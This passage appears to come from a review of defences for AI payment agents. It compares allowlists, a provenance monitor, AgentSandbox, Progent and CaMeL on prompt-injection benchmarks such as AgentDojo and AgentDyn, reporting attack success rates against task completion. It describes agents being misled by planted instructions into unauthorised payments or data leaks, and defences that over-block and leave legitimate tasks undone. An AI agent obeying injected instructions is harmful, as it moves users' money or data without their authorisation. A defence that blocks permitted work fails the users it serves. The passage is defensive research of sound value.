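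With the check in place, 25,370 evaluations ended with money leaving the account, and all of them started with messages from a contestant trying to beat the bank. At Level 4 without the check, the models requested a payment in 79% of evaluations, nearly always to the approved account. Many of these payments were presumably within the bank's rules, since the agent was instructed to make documented transfers to that account, but Uchibeke did not judge which ones were legitimate. A dishonest supplier who owned the account could have collected money it wasn't owed, and the count of forbidden payments would still have been zero.

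Accidental losses are even more likely to go to recipients on the approved list. A firm that pays a genuine invoice twice pays an approved supplier both times. An agent that misreads $600 as $900 overpays the right company by $300. A list of recipients can't catch either mistake, and an amount limit catches the second only if it is tied to the invoice.

Hossain and colleagues give an example with data instead of money. A user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but a misled agent builds the file from the full invoices. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so checking only the last step would not reveal the problem. They propose a monitor that records where each file came from and compares its origins with the user's instructions. When the monitor could block actions, unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another.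 Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. Both agents used small, fairly old models.

The same idea could work for payments if the software traced the amount and account number back to an order a person had placed. The software would need good records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the monitor's information and had it block whatever it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of its ordinary runs.

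### AgentSandbox

Every control so far makes the agent somewhat less useful. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures both the protection and the usefulness of AgentSandbox, a design that combines isolation with least privilege.

In AgentSandbox, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the information the task needs. A firewall checks messages to and from outside services against fixed rules, and another filter examines the results before they reach the long-lived agent. The system then deletes the temporary agent, so a planted instruction shouldn't survive into the next task. During the task, however, the temporary agent can misuse any payment access the task requires.

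The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and one kind of prompt injection. These are the banking results for four of the six setups they compared.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| Only the tools that seem necessary for the task | 15.3% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
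| A detector that stops the agent if it suspects an injection | 0% | 37.5% | 30.6% |
| AgentSandbox | 5.6% | 87.5% | 67.4% |

AgentSandbox prevented most attacks without losing any ordinary banking tasks, though it finished 11 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. The detector stopped every attack but left most of the user's tasks undone.

AgentSandbox cut the average attack success rate across all four AgentDojo settings from 44.4% without a defence to 4.3%. The 44.4% is the average of the figures in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 58.8% instead, which appears to be a mix-up because it matches the average share of tasks completed under attack.

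### Newer tests of protection and usefulness

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows that attack success rate is a limited measure of a defence by itself. Yin compared two pairs of defences on 50 scenarios, and no attack succeeded against either pair. One pair, a warning in the agent's instructions and a keyword filter, also blocked all 20 ordinary tasks. The other pair required a recorded confirmation for risky actions and limited the recipients and values the agent could use, and it allowed all 20.

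The limits alone let 6.7% of attacks through, because those attacks stayed within the permitted values. Requiring confirmation stopped those too, but that result seems to depend on nobody confirming a harmful request, which the experiments with real people give good reason to doubt. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the same pair reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5% and lowered usefulness by 6.9 percentage points. Yin built both pairs, so this isn't an independent test either.

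Outside researchers have rerun two well-known defences, Progent and CaMeL. Progent enforces written rules about which tools an agent may use and what values it may pass to them. CaMeL tracks where information came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested both on all of AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent on the same tasks.

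| Rerun by | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% without an attack |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% without an attack |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL, banking | Not compared here | 37.5% with its policy checks on |
| *Bounded Agents* | Progent, banking | 0% | 59.7% under attack |

All three teams were independent of Progent and CaMeL, but each was promoting its own system and had a reason to want those two to look weak. *Bounded Agents* found almost no difference between Progent and its own system, which makes that comparison more believable. In both reruns of CaMeL, its strictest protection left the agent unable to do most of its work. Progent's attack rate differed between reruns, perhaps because the teams used different models and wrote different rules.

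Results from AgentDojo may overstate how well these defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five of them on a newer set of tasks in which the agent has to adapt as it works. GPT-4o without a defence completed about half of its tasks under attack on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, most of the defences kept the rate above 50%. On the newer tasks, every defence built on GPT-4o brought the rate well below that of the undefended agent, often by blocking legitimate steps. The best performer, Meta SecAlign, dropped from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on the newer tasks. AgentSandbox was also tested on AgentDojo, so it might make agents less useful than its results suggest on the open-ended errands that people now give to shopping agents.
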